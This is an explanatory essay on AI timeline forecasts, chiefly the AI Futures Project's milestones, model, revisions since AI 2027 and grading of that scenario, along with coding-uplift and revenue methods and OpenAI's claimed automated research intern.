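- **Artificial superintelligence:** AI exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional.

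The first two milestones concern only the work of AI companies, so a system could reach both and still do legal work badly. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a demanding version of AGI, and the group labels it "AGI" in charts of its past forecasts.

### From a trend to a date

The group's forecasts start from a mathematical model, which anyone can run on its website with different assumptions. The version of December 2025 works roughly as follows:

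1. It starts with a capability trend, METR's time horizon for software tasks at 80% success.
2. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that would count as an Automated Coder, and the model calculates when the trend will reach it.
3. The model slows the trend to allow for limits on chips, investment and hiring, and speeds it up to allow for AI that helps with AI research.
4. It then estimates how long AI will take to match the best human researchers in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.
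5. Once AI can do all the research, the model calculates how fast AI improves itself.

A computer repeats this many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The median is the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone. Each forecaster then uses their own judgement to adjust the result. In December 2025, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, added a year to the model's dates.

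Feedback from AI to AI research enters in the third step and dominates the fifth. AI that writes code faster lets a company set up experiments sooner, but the experiments still need computing power, so faster coding helps less and less. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment, but good ideas become harder to find. In the model's median case, if only taste were improving, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20% longer than the one before. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time. If the first doubling takes a year, four doublings take 64 months under the newer assumption and 30 under the older one.

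The group admits that data supports only some of the model's values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusted the model less for the period after AI automates research than for the period before.

### *AI 2027* and the later dates of 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company that automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can fall years after the most likely year. For example, a forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and the other 50% spread thinly over later years has 2027 as the most likely year but a median at the end of 2029.

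When AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median was 2028. Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. When the AI Futures Project released its new model, several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects this error, but the medians had also moved later. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was December 2030, and Eli Lifland's had moved from 2031 to 2035.

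Changes to the model explain more of this shift than anything that happened in 2025. With Lifland's median values, the new model put full coding automation about five years later than the old one. Two of those years came from predicting that AI would speed up progress less before it automated coding. The old model's builders had unknowingly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, even as ideas became harder to find. Accounting for the computing power needed to run experiments added about a year, slower expected growth in computing power and staff added another, and revised estimates of other values accounted for the rest.

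In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* argued that progress that year had not been unusually fast, and that AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. Kokotajlo broadly agreed. This pessimism lasted less than a year. By May 2026, METR's faster trend pointed to AI reaching that level around spring 2028.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
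|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In August Lifland expected AI to take over coding in January 2030. Three months later he expected it to take over all AI research in 2027. The second milestone is harder, so this last change is larger than the gap between the dates.

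### Grading the scenario

The group also checks *AI 2027* against events and expresses the result as a pace. If the scenario predicted that a score would rise by 20 points in a year and it rose by 13, reality would be moving at 65% of the scenario's pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the overall pace at 65% in early 2026. The figure depends on how one averages. Counting all 15 numerical predictions equally, seven of which concerned computing power, gave a median of 84%. By August the group put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%.

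The scenario correctly predicted that coding agents would sometimes save people days of work in 2025 but remain unreliable, and that personal assistants would struggle to attract users. It overestimated the leading company's advantage, putting it at three to nine months when the real gap between the top American companies was at most about two. It also predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen. The group's largest numerical error was in forecasting how prominent AI would be in a public opinion survey.

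One missed prediction matters more than these because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up research. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, this speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted at that point. The overall 65% came mainly from benchmark scores, data centres and other measures less directly tied to how useful AI is in practice. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but weaker evidence that AI is speeding up research.

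In November the group concluded from METR's report that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. AI can't have improved enough in three months to explain that reversal. METR's estimate covered the period since October 2025, so much of the change came from better information about what had already happened inside Anthropic. Even with a precise prediction published a year and a half earlier, outsiders couldn't tell whether progress was far behind it or ahead of it.

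### Three years or one

In their April 2026 update, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates for Automated Coder earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 and other new models had continued the fast trend in METR's data, so Kokotajlo cut the doubling time he used from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

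The second change removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings. At four months each, the milestone arrives roughly six months sooner, although no AI system has become any better at anything. The table applies both changes to a plain exponential, starting from the 80% horizon of 1.5 hours that was the record in April and counting 2,000 working hours in a year:

| Required horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Date reached |
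|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 12.0 | Autumn 2031 |
| 3 years | 4 months | 12.0 | Spring 2030 |
| 1 year | 4 months | 10.4 | September 2029 |

The new doubling time, which is based on measurements, moves the date about 18 months earlier, and the new threshold accounts for the remaining six. Kokotajlo's actual median, mid-2028, was more than a year earlier than the last date in the table. His model assumes that AI speeds up its own development and that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. The second assumption matters more than either change in April. In December, replacing it alone with a plain exponential had moved the forecast for Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034.

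Choosing the required horizon brings back part of the problem with AGI, because people can agree on what an Automated Coder is and still disagree about which measurement would show that one exists. In December, Kokotajlo had wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough or a 100-year horizon would be needed. Those answers are about ten doublings apart, or nearly three and a half years at the faster rate. The group isn't sure that any finite horizon would be enough.

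The disagreement is still easier to handle than one about AGI. Kokotajlo published both the old threshold and the new one, so a reader who prefers the three-year threshold can add the six months back. When Hassabis's estimate for AGI went from 5–10 years to 2–3, outsiders couldn't tell how much of the change came from a different definition and how much from a different forecast.

### Coding uplift and revenue

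Because of these weaknesses, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August to add two other ways of estimating when an Automated Coder will arrive. They prefer the one based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the part due to AI is the uplift minus 1. They assume that this part doubles at regular intervals, so an uplift of 2 would grow to 3, 5, 9 and then 17.

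Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the part due to AI doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part due to AI therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Requiring an uplift of 32, the figure in the group's full model, would delay this by only three and a half months, so the choice of threshold is much less of a problem than it is in forecasts based on time horizons.

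The difficulty moves to the starting point and the growth rate:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic staff survey, April) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The lower bound comes from METR's second trial with software developers. The trend comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part due to AI therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened this to about three and a half months because the model in the later survey, Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth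 was slower.

The two surveys measure slightly different things. The 1.25 figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey. People are also bad at judging their own uplift, as METR's first trial found.

Kokotajlo answers that a constant bias won't affect the trend. This is correct if staff always overstate the part of their speed due to AI by the same factor. But if they overstate their total speed by a quarter, a reported uplift of 1.25 is really 1, which means AI added nothing, and a doubling time can't be calculated from zero. Small errors in the early surveys therefore have a large effect on the estimated growth rate.

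Developer productivity is also becoming harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that many developers now run several agents on different tasks at once, so timing a single task no longer measures how much they get done.

The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecaster guesses how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on how much computing power a company reserves for customers and what it charges them. Guessing the threshold is also at least as hard as before.

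All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident because he had chosen his values without working out the results. But the same person chose the values for each method, and the group concedes that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader also pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates were no closer than before, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The two forecasters shared a model, a set of milestones and most of their evidence, but their dates for Automated Coder were still more than two years apart.

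### A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027

That gap largely closed on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if companies did not deliberately slow down. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their main reason was METR's report, from which they calculated that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

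Their model had not prepared them for this. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The group tried several methods of working out what it implied:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
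| Uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The date of February 2027 deserves the least weight. It comes only from the runs of Kokotajlo's August model that had a speed-up of 1.7 by November. Fewer than 4% of runs did, and they tend to have the most explosive assumptions. Keeping only these runs makes sense if the model is sound and METR is right, but if the model is faulty, they may match November by accident and be wrong about everything afterwards. The group looked for a fault and reached no strong conclusion. It also found that adding a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May, made the date later.

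The other methods are simpler and still mostly give 2027, but several share the same weak points. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's scores were rising ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how difficult the tests were assumed to be. Even if METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is right, the speed-up due to AI could be anywhere from 1.08 to 2.5 times, and the low end would leave almost none of the evidence that changed the group's mind.

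In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that small differences in acceleration lead to very different dates, and that people shouldn't treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thinks much of what METR reported was unsurprising, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing their own acceleration for months. On that view, the group's dates moved too far in November partly because they had moved too little before.

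The condition about slowing down also means that if companies pause, as the group wants, nobody will be able to say whether the forecast was right.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has set itself similar dated goals. In October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected to have AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

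According to the announcement, by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures the work handed to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but so did many researchers' access to agents, and OpenAI had more computing power available. KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* objects that such figures measure activity, and that more experiments can produce more useless leads.

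Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. The definition is also lenient, with no minimum success rate and no limit on how much direction people may give. An agent that finished one three-day task in ten, with a researcher correcting it every hour, could arguably qualify, as could one that finished nine in ten after a single instruction. OpenAI's claim is probably true by the weaker standard, given how well agents do on METR's long tasks, but outsiders can't check whether it is true by the stricter one.

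Outsiders could test this if OpenAI let them. Before the deadline, for instance, OpenAI could have given an outside organisation 50 finished research tasks that had each taken its staff two to four days, and agreed that an AI system must complete half of them, with no more than an hour of human help, to count as an intern. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which is evidence that a company can give outsiders enough access for such a test.

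The 2028 goal will be harder to judge because the automated researcher would set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026), and questions are harder to grade than finished tasks. But OpenAI's figures for 2026 provide a baseline. They show that its agents did little of the planning and contributed few of the main ideas. If agents are choosing the questions by March 2028, they should be doing more of both.

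OpenAI says that its automated researcher will work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet its goal with a system much less capable than a Superhuman AI Researcher. The AI Futures Project expects the more capable system, and expects it before OpenAI's target date. A company's goal isn't a median forecast, and OpenAI chose its date before the acceleration of 2026, but the comparison is still evidence that AI companies don't always give the earliest dates.

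### Choices that no company will make

The AI Futures Project's milestones depend on what a company would prefer if it had to choose between all of its engineers and all of its coding AI, a choice no company will ever face. The group therefore uses a more exact test, under which an Automated Coder exists if AI working alone, on 5% of the company's computing power, could write code as fast as the current human engineers could without AI.

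By this standard, an Automated Coder might arrive without any engineers losing their jobs. The group estimates that engineers using AI would by then be about 20 times as fast as engineers without it. AI alone might only match the engineers without it, so a company that dismissed its engineers could lose most of its speed. Someone watching for layoffs could therefore miss the milestone, or see layoffs that had another cause and wrongly conclude that it had been reached.

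A company could run the test on a small scale by giving one project to agents alone and a similar project to engineers without AI, then comparing the results. Engineers who have worked with AI for years might be slower without it than they once were, which would make the agents look better by comparison, and few companies would want to pay engineers to work without AI. Still, the experiment is possible, unlike a test of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

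Even the small version is difficult for a Superhuman AI Researcher, because the comparison is with the best researchers in the world and depends on research taste. P-Zero Research has tried to measure taste. Its preliminary results show Claude Opus 5 matching human experts on tasks with checkable answers, according to Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project. But METR's researchers found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful. Both results can be right, but they lead to very different estimates of how far AI still has to go.

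### From AI research to other work

Forecasting when AI will do a lawyer's work also requires estimating how long it will take to get from automated AI research to ability in other fields. The group calls this part of its model "very rough". Mowshowitz expects recursive self-improvement to make this transition quick.

The group's November forecasts imply something similar. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top experts at AI research, so in the model it comes after a Superhuman AI Researcher. Suppose one of the forecasters gives the Superhuman AI Researcher a 70% chance of arriving before 2028 and Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 50% chance. That forecaster must then think the second has about a 71% chance of arriving before 2028 if the first does.

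That is a lot to expect in a few months. AI researchers can practise on problems that a computer scores within hours, while a lawyer may wait years for a court's decision, and much of what an experienced professional knows isn't in any training data. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that strong AGI would have to learn from long use in the real world. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) treated the matter as open, asking eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters separate questions about faster AI progress and its effects on society.

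The two views differ most clearly on learning on the job. In December 2025 Kokotajlo named it as one of two limitations of current AI that he found especially plausible, but he doubted that AI had to overcome it before automating research. A company could instead give its agents enormous files of notes and regularly retrain them on what the others had learned. With those aids, System X might become a Superhuman AI Researcher while still failing Legg's test for minimal AGI. Kokotajlo expects that AI would then soon discover how to learn as people do. If it didn't, AI research could be fully automated while an AI working at a law firm still repeated mistakes that the firm had already corrected.
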